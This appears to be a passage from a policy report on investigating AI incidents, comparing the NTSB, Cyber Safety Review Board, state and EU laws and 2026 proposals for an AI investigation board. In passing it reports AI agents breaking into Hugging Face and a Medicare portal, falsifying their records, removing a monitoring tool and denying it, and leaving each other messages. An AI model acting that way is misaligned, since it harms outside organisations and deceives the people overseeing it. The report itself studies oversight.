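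Congress barred claimants from using the NTSB's report in a suit for damages. They can still use the facts that investigators collected, because NTSB rules treat factual reports separately from the board's conclusions. Unlike the Air Force's safety privilege, which protects witnesses, the NTSB's arrangement mostly protects the board from becoming an expert witness in every lawsuit after a crash. What witnesses tell NTSB investigators generally becomes public.

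This arrangement can be harsh. The father of a pilot who had died in a crash tried to challenge the NTSB's conclusion about its cause. In 2015, a federal appeals court refused to hear the case because the conclusion had no legal consequences. He could ask the NTSB to reconsider, but no judge would review its answer.

### What manufacturers may do

The NTSB has about 445 staff, far too few to include an expert on every engine and computer in every aircraft. It relies on the party system, in which manufacturers, airlines, unions and others lend it people who know the equipment. The FAA is entitled to take part, and the NTSB chooses the other parties.

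| Stage | What a party may do | What the NTSB keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Send technical staff to join the working groups | Choosing the parties and leading each group |
| Sharing information | Use what it learns to fix urgent safety problems | Deciding what becomes public, and when |
| Analysis | Submit its own proposed findings and probable cause | Writing the draft report, which parties do not see |
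| Decision | Watch the public meeting | Voting |

Parties may not send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents a claimant. Participants must also certify in writing that they are there to assist the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. The NTSB can exclude a party that breaks the rules. It excluded Tesla in 2018, after the company published its own explanation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software before the investigation was finished. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice.

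Critics think the party system lets manufacturers shape the inquiry from within. A manufacturer's engineers know which tests would be awkward for the company and can choose not to suggest them. The manufacturer also learns a great deal about the accident months before the victims' families do, whatever agreements its employees have signed.

The 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, which killed 230 people, supports this criticism. Investigators suspected that vapour had ignited in the Boeing 747's centre fuel tank. Boeing told them it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory, but it later emerged that the company had studied flammable vapour in that tank on military 747s. The NTSB still reached the right explanation, though it had to work without a document held by Boeing, its main technical partner.

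NTSB chairman Jim Hall asked the research institute RAND to examine how the agency investigated accidents. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system was essential because nobody else knew as much about how an aircraft was designed and operated. But they found that the parties' conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of some investigations. They wanted the NTSB to make more use of independent specialists from NASA, government laboratories and universities. More than a decade later, the NTSB still relied on the parties in much the same way.

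A good and common defence of including the manufacturer is that nobody else knows the machine. An investigator who refused Boeing's help would take much longer to understand a Boeing aircraft and would probably make more mistakes. The parties can also check each other. A manufacturer has an interest in showing that the airline maintained the aircraft badly, the airline in showing that the design was poor, and the pilots' union in showing that the crew followed their training. When they all sit in the same working group, each has more difficulty leaving out an inconvenient fact.

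This check fails when only one party understands the evidence. Boeing's study of the fuel tank was internal, and neither the airline nor the union could have known it existed.

### An Uber test car in Tempe

The NTSB has already investigated a death caused partly by experimental AI software. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

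The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so the system relied on the operator to respond.

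The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB looked beyond the distracted operator and the software bug to ask why one person's attention had been the last protection for everyone else on the road. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported. It rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were watching the road. The unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB attributed all of this to an "inadequate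 safety culture".

The investigators also criticised the regulators. Arizona had let companies test automated cars without first reviewing their safety plans, and still did not require such a review when the report came out. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them and had no adequate process for evaluating them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. NHTSA might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to admit that its own voluntary policy was too weak.

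Even so, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber's failings come second, as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. This order is defensible, since the operator could have prevented the death that night, but it misleads a hurried reader about where most of the report's lessons lie. Lebow and colleagues had recommended a fuller statement of causation almost twenty years earlier. The criminal case focused even more on the operator. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

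Uber made changes during the 20 months before the report came out. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again. It also told the NTSB that, according to its own testing, its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

The Tempe inquiry is probably the best evidence that the NTSB's method can work on AI. Its investigators examined a private company's software, logs and staffing decisions, and traced the causes to management and the government. METR's team at OpenAI had more difficult technical evidence to examine, but it had agreed in advance to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of its inquiry.

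### Who can dismiss the investigators

The NTSB would have little independence from the FAA if someone responsible for the FAA could freely dismiss the board's members. Congress therefore gave the five members staggered five-year terms, allowed no more than three to come from one party, and let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On 5 May 2025, the White House sent Alvin Brown, one of the board's members, a one-sentence email ending his appointment almost 20 months early without giving a reason. Brown sued, and his lawyers argued that the president did not need unlimited power over a board that mostly investigates accidents and makes recommendations. The board also hears appeals from pilots and others who have lost their licences, but appeals take up only about 2% of its budget and staff. According to Fortune (2025), the administration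 replied that the legal protection against dismissal was unconstitutional. Brown, who is Black, later added a claim of racial discrimination.

The outcome depended on *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June, the majority held that the president may dismiss the commission's members at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The justices left open whether Congress could still protect officials who hold no executive power. On 31 October, a federal judge ruled that NTSB members do hold executive power and dismissed Brown's case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Unless a higher court disagrees, the law Congress wrote now gives NTSB members very little protection from dismissal.

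The majority in *Slaughter* argued that the president can't answer to voters for officials whom nobody can remove. This argument has some force for an agency that writes rules and fines companies. For an accident board, it creates a conflict of interest, because the president also heads the agencies that the board examines. For example, the mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025 involved an Army helicopter and airspace that the FAA controlled, and the president could now dismiss every board member who voted on its cause.

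The exception that the Supreme Court left open may not help much. An inquiry with no power to demand evidence might qualify, but it would depend on the goodwill of the company it was examining. The legal powers that free investigators from that dependence could therefore leave them more exposed to the president.

President Trump removed a second member, the Republican Todd Inman, in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that his removal and the arrival of a new Republican left the board evenly split between the parties. By November it had three members and two empty seats.

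No public evidence shows that either dismissal changed the result of an investigation. In September 2026 the board still rejected a third of the FAA's responses to its recommendations on the Washington collision. But outsiders would probably never know if a member softened a report's wording to keep their job.

A lack of money can also stop an investigation, even if nobody interferes with it. The NTSB had a budget of about $145 million in 2025. It must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that Congress can see the original request before anyone cuts it. Lebow and colleagues warned in 2000 that a run of high-profile crashes had stretched the agency's resources to the limit. During the government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, the NTSB sent most of its staff home and did not send investigators to some accidents that they would normally have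 visited.

### What aviation has and AI lacks

People who want an NTSB for AI often have airliner crashes in mind. These crashes are rare and can't be hidden, so a board can investigate every one thoroughly. AI incidents can go unnoticed, like the January break-in that Anthropic missed for months. They may also be too numerous to investigate one by one, so an AI board would need a rule for deciding which were serious enough. Aviation has long had definitions for this, based mainly on deaths, injuries and damage.

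Aviation investigators also have physical evidence. Police guard the wreckage, and regulations specify what an airliner's flight recorder must store. An AI developer keeps its transcripts on its own servers and chooses what they record and how long to keep them. OpenAI's wiped server shows how easily such evidence can disappear, even when nobody means to hide it. The Tempe investigators relied on a company's digital records, but they also had a damaged car, a public road and police who arrived within minutes. AI's one advantage here is that investigators can sometimes rerun the model.

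The United States also has no agency that certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so there is no regulator to separate the investigators from, and the conflict of interest lies mostly with the developers. The NTSB benefits from having a regulator, so the lack of one may not make an independent AI board easier to set up. Companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because the FAA can ground them, and many of the board's recommendations are requests for the FAA to make something compulsory. An AI board without a regulator would have to send most of its recommendations to the developer that had just had the accident.

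An AI board would also find it hard to assemble parties that could check one another. In aviation, one company usually builds the aircraft and another flies it, and both have engineers who understand it. OpenAI, by contrast, trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, ran them, designed their restrictions and monitored them. Hugging Face had strong reason to want OpenAI's mistakes exposed, but its engineers had never worked with the models. Engineers from Anthropic or Google would have understood the models much better, but OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to keep a competitor away from its training records.

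## Legal power to start an inquiry and compel evidence

An airline has to report a crash, and the NTSB can then subpoena its records and take custody of the wreckage. American legislators addressing AI incidents have mostly copied the duty to report but not the power to investigate. The developer decides what goes into its report, and an official who has no right to see the underlying transcripts knows little more than what the company has made public.

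### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that details those duties.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | Much the same list, after amendments in 2026 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
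| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Recipient's power to inspect | None under the act | Little | Documents, and access to the model |

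The 2026 break-ins apparently injured no one, so most of California's triggers did not apply. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The reporting trigger for deception fits these incidents better. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own records, and another OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool and then denied it. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges first whether it does. Tyler Johnston is therefore probably right in practice that US transparency laws would not have covered these incidents, though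 a strict lawyer could dispute this.

The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a 72-hour limit would not have helped Anthropic find Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in any sooner, and it does not make companies search their old transcripts. Legislators could do more by requiring developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period and search them regularly than by shortening the deadline.

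In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia's data breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which works when the intruder is a criminal who would never report anything. But when the intruder is a company's software, the company may be the only one that knows about the breach, and the law does not require it to report what happened.

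### What officials can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services can't demand the logs behind a report that a developer files under SB 53. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation and has general powers to subpoena documents, but needs some reason to suspect a violation. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, which may be its most useful provision for starting an inquiry, because an engineer who has seen the transcripts can contradict a reassuring report. New York's Department of Financial Services sends examiners into banks, but the RAISE Act doesn't appear to give it a similar right to inspect AI developers.

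The EU's AI Office can go much further. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to its source code. It can appoint independent experts to help with the evaluation, and it can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers. The EU's AI Act does not mention compulsory interviews with staff, so the people who decided that OpenAI's hacking test could continue on 27 June might not have to explain that decision.

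Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to the 2026 break-ins. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported the argument that this exempts the developers' tests. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so on a plain reading the exclusion covers it.

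One reply is that one of OpenAI's models was already public. A less promising reply is that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which could include an agent loose on the internet. The act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking also suggest the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells models in the EU has to manage the risks it creates while developing them.

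An exemption for research makes sense when the research cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. These tests did harm outsiders, and preventing such harm is the usual reason for regulation. The sceptical lawyers may still be right about the text. If they are, the strongest investigative power that any government holds over AI developers would not cover the stage at which their models did the most damage this year.

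### The inquiries opened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. METR, which had no legal power to demand evidence, could tell OpenAI that its 285 transcripts were probably not enough, but OpenAI could have declined to provide more.

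The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has the strongest powers of the bodies now involved. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and plans to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began its investigation in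 the summer.

On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The FTC can demand the company's emails and question the executives under oath. Such documents could answer questions that METR had agreed not to ask, and OpenAI can't limit the FTC's request to seven questions and eighteen days.

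The FTC's scope is also limited, though, because it looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a misled customer. An FTC case would depend on what OpenAI had promised the public, so the agency could read every relevant document and publish nothing about why the agents behaved as they did. It also keeps investigations confidential until it settles or sues, and many end without either.

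The FTC's demands may discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a CBS report that the agency also planned to request information from METR. This is a sensible way for officials to learn what people who have read the transcripts already know. But developers will notice that a regulator can subpoena outsiders' notes, and cautious lawyers will advise against inviting them.

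### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress acted sooner than the FTC but less forcefully. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about its security on 31 July. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and a document request, both due by 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" to continue the test after staff knew that agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company's report "redacted many important details".

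Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately and set an earlier deadline of 24 September. TechSpot reported that he asked about previous containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was concerned that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident".

A Senate committee can subpoena evidence, but a letter is only a request, so a company can answer it by pointing to what it has already published. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had criticised the METR inquiry's scope, asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI's reply of 31 August pointed him to a conference presentation, its blog post, the METR report and other technical reports. Casar's office called this insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. When Hawley's investigation began, OpenAI likewise told ABC News that it had already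 investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

A congressional committee can examine management, the regulators and the law itself, a wider scope than any agency has, and it can publish what it likes. But the chairman sets the agenda, staff rarely have the technical skill to question a transcript, and an election can end the inquiry. Nothing that Hawley's subcommittee has obtained appears to be public yet.

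State attorneys general have publicly done the least about the break-ins so far. Several had expressed interest in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, but for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Attorneys general can subpoena documents under state consumer law, with much the same limits on scope as the FTC has.

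### Why the police are a poor substitute

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Detectives can get search warrants, and once a company expects a criminal investigation, anyone who deliberately destroys evidence risks prison. That protection would be valuable in AI investigations because routinely rebuilding a server can erase the agents' messages.

The purpose of a criminal investigation is to determine whether a person committed a crime. The main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and possibly nobody at OpenAI intended to do so. A prosecutor who reaches that conclusion will end the investigation. Engineers who run similar tests at other companies will still need to know why the barriers failed, but they will probably never see the evidence, because grand jury material is secret and prosecutors seldom explain a decision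 not to charge.

Engineers who might face criminal charges have more reason to keep quiet than those who fear only dismissal. Police cyber units are good at tracing an intruder to a server and a person, but they have little reason to know how to rerun a model from the middle of a transcript, or to ask whether training rewarded cheating.

### When the government ran the test

Officials can also help cause an AI incident. An inquiry into the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests would need to examine why the Claude model took unauthorised actions and whether the institute had set sensible limits and watched closely enough.

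The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident, but this case is a good reason to be careful about having existing testing institutes investigate AI developers. An institute that tests models will sooner or later have to investigate its own test, or one designed like it, and it relies on developers' goodwill for early access to new models. The FAA had a similar problem when a part it had approved broke. People who want governments to investigate developers often assume the institutes should do it because they already employ people who understand the models. A government could instead let the institute lend those experts to an inquiry, as manufacturers lend engineers to the NTSB, while someone else writes the conclusions.

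### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an NTSB-style board for cybersecurity incidents. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software updates and used it to enter federal agencies. The board had about 15 part-time members from government and industry, and its deputy chair was a Google executive. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security and had no subpoena power.

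Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but the board never investigated it. The department had it study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, instead. ProPublica reported in 2024 that officials had considered a SolarWinds study redundant because others had already examined the attack. It also reported that the hackers, after getting in, had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that a Microsoft employee had warned the company about for years. A full inquiry might have revealed this in 2022. The board failed here because it did not control which incidents it investigated, not because it lacked subpoena power.

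The board's best work was its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In 2023, hackers linked to China had forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. The review concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

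The board also caught a mistake in the probable explanation Microsoft had published in September 2023 of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft later told the board that it had found no evidence for part of that explanation, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation when outsiders were about to read the evidence.

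A body without subpoena power wrote a harsher report about a powerful company than many people had expected. Microsoft cooperated, and had strong reasons to, because the government was both the victim and one of its largest customers. A frontier AI developer might feel the same pressure if its agents broke into a federal agency, but not necessarily if they attacked a smaller company like Hugging Face. Industry members were less of a problem than critics had feared. The deputy chair, whose employer competes with Microsoft, did not serve in that role for the review. But if a board for AI also relied on part-time members who work in the industry, they would constantly have to step aside, because there are only a few frontier developers and most experts have ties to at least one.

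In 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress never did. In January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. This ended the board's unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. The new administration could end the board with a memo because a presidential order had created it. A president would need Congress to abolish the NTSB, though he can now probably dismiss its members.

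### Proposals for an AI investigation body

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents in 2024, before the break-ins. It combined the agency with compulsory reports from developers, voluntary reports from anybody inside the industry, and reports from the public, so the agency would not have to wait for the developer to decide that something had gone wrong. CSET found that healthcare, which relied on voluntary reports, missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

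Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a more detailed proposal in The Guardian in September 2026, calling for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. They noted that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. Common Dreams described the proposal at length.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, instead support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

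| Control | CSET | Arnold and Llerena | Freedman and Hadfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A significant incident, which outsiders can report | Clear triggers set by law | Routine checks, with no incident needed |
| Scope | Root causes | Limited to the incident | The company's safety framework |
| Appointment and funding | Independent agency | Federal body that can hire outside experts such as METR | Licensed private organisations competing in a market |
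| Access to evidence | Compulsory reports and possibly automated data collection | Power to compel documents and testimony and to examine systems | Depends on the terms of the licence and the law |
| Publication | Recommendations, and lessons for the public | Public findings, with legal protection for some confidential material | A verdict that others can rely on, like an audit opinion |
| Follow-up | Evidence for policymakers | Left mostly to regulators and Congress | Repeated checks and, in time, insurers |

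In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposes starting with a congressional investigation. Toh wants the government to evaluate systemic failures to inform regulation. Congress could begin without a new law, and the company would not control the inquiry's scope or the publication of its findings. Congress is better suited to a one-off inquiry into the events of summer 2026 than to a steady flow of incidents, because legislators lose interest and technical staff take time to train.

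Only CSET's agency and Arnold and Llerena's federal body would reliably investigate the next break-in. Verification might prevent some incidents, and a verifier that knew a company well could help investigators after one. But Freedman and Hadfield don't resolve the problem that Gujarat's pollution auditors had. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, licensing will exclude the worst verifiers, but the rest will still have a reason to be lenient. Freedman also runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, and so is not a neutral judge of it.

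Arnold and Llerena's limit on scope would make their proposal easier for companies to accept, and it would prevent investigators from using one accident as an excuse to search everything. However, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other messages six weeks before the attack. If the limit were read narrowly, a board could examine only the attack itself and might repeat the gap in METR's inquiry. The law would need to let investigators trace causes as far back as the evidence allows.

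### Cost, staff, secrecy and speed

The NTSB's budget is small compared with what AI developers spend on computing, so cost is a weak objection to an AI board. But Congress has to approve the money every year and can underfund an agency that angers influential people.

Staffing is a harder problem. A board with 50 investigators that assigned five to each incident for six months could finish 20 inquiries a year. OpenAI's disclosure page alone listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from two months. The board would have to ignore many cases, and even 50 qualified people would be difficult to find on government pay. Arnold and Llerena would bring in groups like METR as contractors, which would solve part of the problem. These contractors would have their own ties to the industry through friends and former employers, but the company under investigation could not dismiss them.

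The threshold for starting an inquiry would also need care. A threshold based on deaths, as in California, would have excluded every known break-in of 2026, while one based on any unauthorised access would give the board too many trivial cases. A workable rule might require an inquiry when an agent enters an outside organisation's systems and causes damage or takes private data, and let the board decide which other cases to investigate. The board has to make that decision itself, because a minister who could direct it to other cases could repeat what happened with SolarWinds.

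Developers worry about secrecy for both good and bad reasons. A board would hold training methods that competitors and foreign governments want, and any leak could be damaging. Arnold and Llerena accept that some confidential information needs protection by law. The board would then decide what to cut, and a court could review its decision. This is better than leaving the decision to the company, but it would not remove the difficulty METR had at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence was also the most sensitive.

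An AI board could publish urgent warnings before it finishes its full explanation, so the objection that investigations are too slow is often overstated. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash in Tempe, and a developer can replace its models several times in that period. But the NTSB made its recommendations on the DC-10's cargo door 24 days after the accident near Windsor. An AI board should also take a copy of the model and its transcripts straight away, before the developer can deactivate the model.

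A federal board would add another inquiry to the several already under way, and each takes up time that engineers could spend on repairs. Arnold and Llerena would give a single agency priority over the others. Prosecutors and the FTC would resist this, but it would help witnesses, who may now have to consider how four other audiences will interpret what they tell a safety investigator.

### What Washington has chosen so far

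The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws might follow.

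Within a month, the administration had also begun to make demands. Without them, little would have distinguished the pledge from earlier ones. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that a Claude model under test had submitted visa applications. In October, the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, responded by telling the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. This demand is faster than any deadline in the state laws and has no threshold of death or injury. It is unclear what law would let the task force punish a company that did not report an incident, or inspect one that did.

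Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. He is also a vice chair of the task force, which negotiates the companies' voluntary commitments. He may keep the two roles apart, but a lenient outcome from the FTC would look like part of a bargain. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

In December the signatories, with SpaceX now replacing its xAI division, agreed to dates. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies choose them, and the pledge does not require the companies to share the findings with anyone outside. An auditor hired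 this way might notice a badly isolated test machine before an agent does, but after an incident it would have no right to the transcripts beyond what the company allowed.

Congress has not set up a board with the legal power to take evidence after an AI incident. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, with Casar sponsoring the House version, to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would create verifiers, but neither bill would create such a board.

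## Whether findings lead to reform

A board with full legal power to gather evidence could still publish an excellent report that changes nothing. Someone, usually at a regulator or company with other priorities, has to turn its findings into a rule or a redesign. The NTSB publishes the outcome of each of its recommendations, so its records are a good place to see how often findings lead to reform.

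### How an NTSB recommendation works

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to an organisation that could carry it out, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a trade union, and can issue it before the investigation ends. Recipients can refuse, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the secretary of transportation to reply formally within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. DOT (2026), an internal order, sets a limit of 30 days for urgent recommendations. The statute covers only the secretary. The NTSB asks recipients in general to respond, as the first tip in its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

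The board then gives the recommendation a public status. It rates the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable while the recommendation is open, and again when the board closes it. A recipient can't close a recommendation by announcing that it has dealt with the problem. Closing one usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB keeps pressing for recommendations that have not been adopted. Its staff made 138 follow-up calls and emails in 2025, and the board repeats old recommendations when a similar accident happens. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on all charter and similar for-hire flights. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that the board has repeated this recommendation five times, after crashes that killed at least 19 people. Officials who refuse a recommendation know that reporters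 and lawyers will read their reasons after the next crash.

### What the adoption rate hides

By September 2025 the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008, which suggests that it is cumulative. If so, it is a poor guide to how recipients behave now, because even if every recipient refused for a year, it would fall by only about one percentage point.

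The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, so 90% were acceptable. The NTSB's website gives lower counts, 67 and nine, but nearly the same proportion. The report's figures for three federal regulators are less favorable.

| Regulator | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open, response unacceptable |
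|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (aviation) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| NHTSA (road safety) | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |

The road and rail regulators both had a perfect rate for the year, but recommendations that an agency has neither acted on nor finally refused stay open and do not count against it. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), of the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, found that the railroad regulator had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024. That comparison is a little unfair to the regulator, since some of the 81 were quite new. The agency said it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of its 102 open recommendations.

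The rate also counts easy recommendations the same as hard ones. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county to update its emergency plans. The county did, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptable. But since a 1980 derailment in Kentucky, the NTSB has wanted a legal limit on rail wear. A 1998 study sponsored by the regulator found that limits would improve safety. In 2021, worn rail contributed to a derailment in Montana that killed three people, and the NTSB found that its proposed limit would have forced the railroad to replace that rail. The NTSB asked for a limit again in 2023, and the regulator replied that it would consider one.

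Regulators have a reasonable defence for delays in acting on recommendations. The NTSB can recommend anything it thinks would save lives, but the FAA generally has to show that a major rule is worth its cost. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that this system causes the delays, not a lack of will.

### Fifty years of train control

In 1969 two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB responded in October 1970 by asking the regulator only to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at certain points, according to Railway Age. Many accounts treat this request as the NTSB's first call for positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The common claim that regulators ignored the NTSB for 50 years is therefore a little unfair to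 them, at least for the early decades, when the modern technology did not exist.

The NTSB put train control on its list of most-wanted improvements in 1990. By then, 71 accidents that train control could have prevented had killed 197 people. Four more serious crashes followed in 2004 and 2005, including one in South Carolina that released chlorine gas and killed nine. In October 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that required train control, but it had not become law by 12 September 2008. That day a commuter-train driver who was texting ran a stop signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. President Bush signed the requirement into law a month later, with a deadline at the end of 2015.

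The railroads resisted, with some justification. The regulator itself estimated in 2010 that train control would cost roughly 20 times the value of its safety benefits, so it would probably never have required the system without an order from Congress. The railroads' trade association sued over the rule and lobbied for more time. It reported spending $69 million on lobbying from 2008 to 2015, including on other issues.

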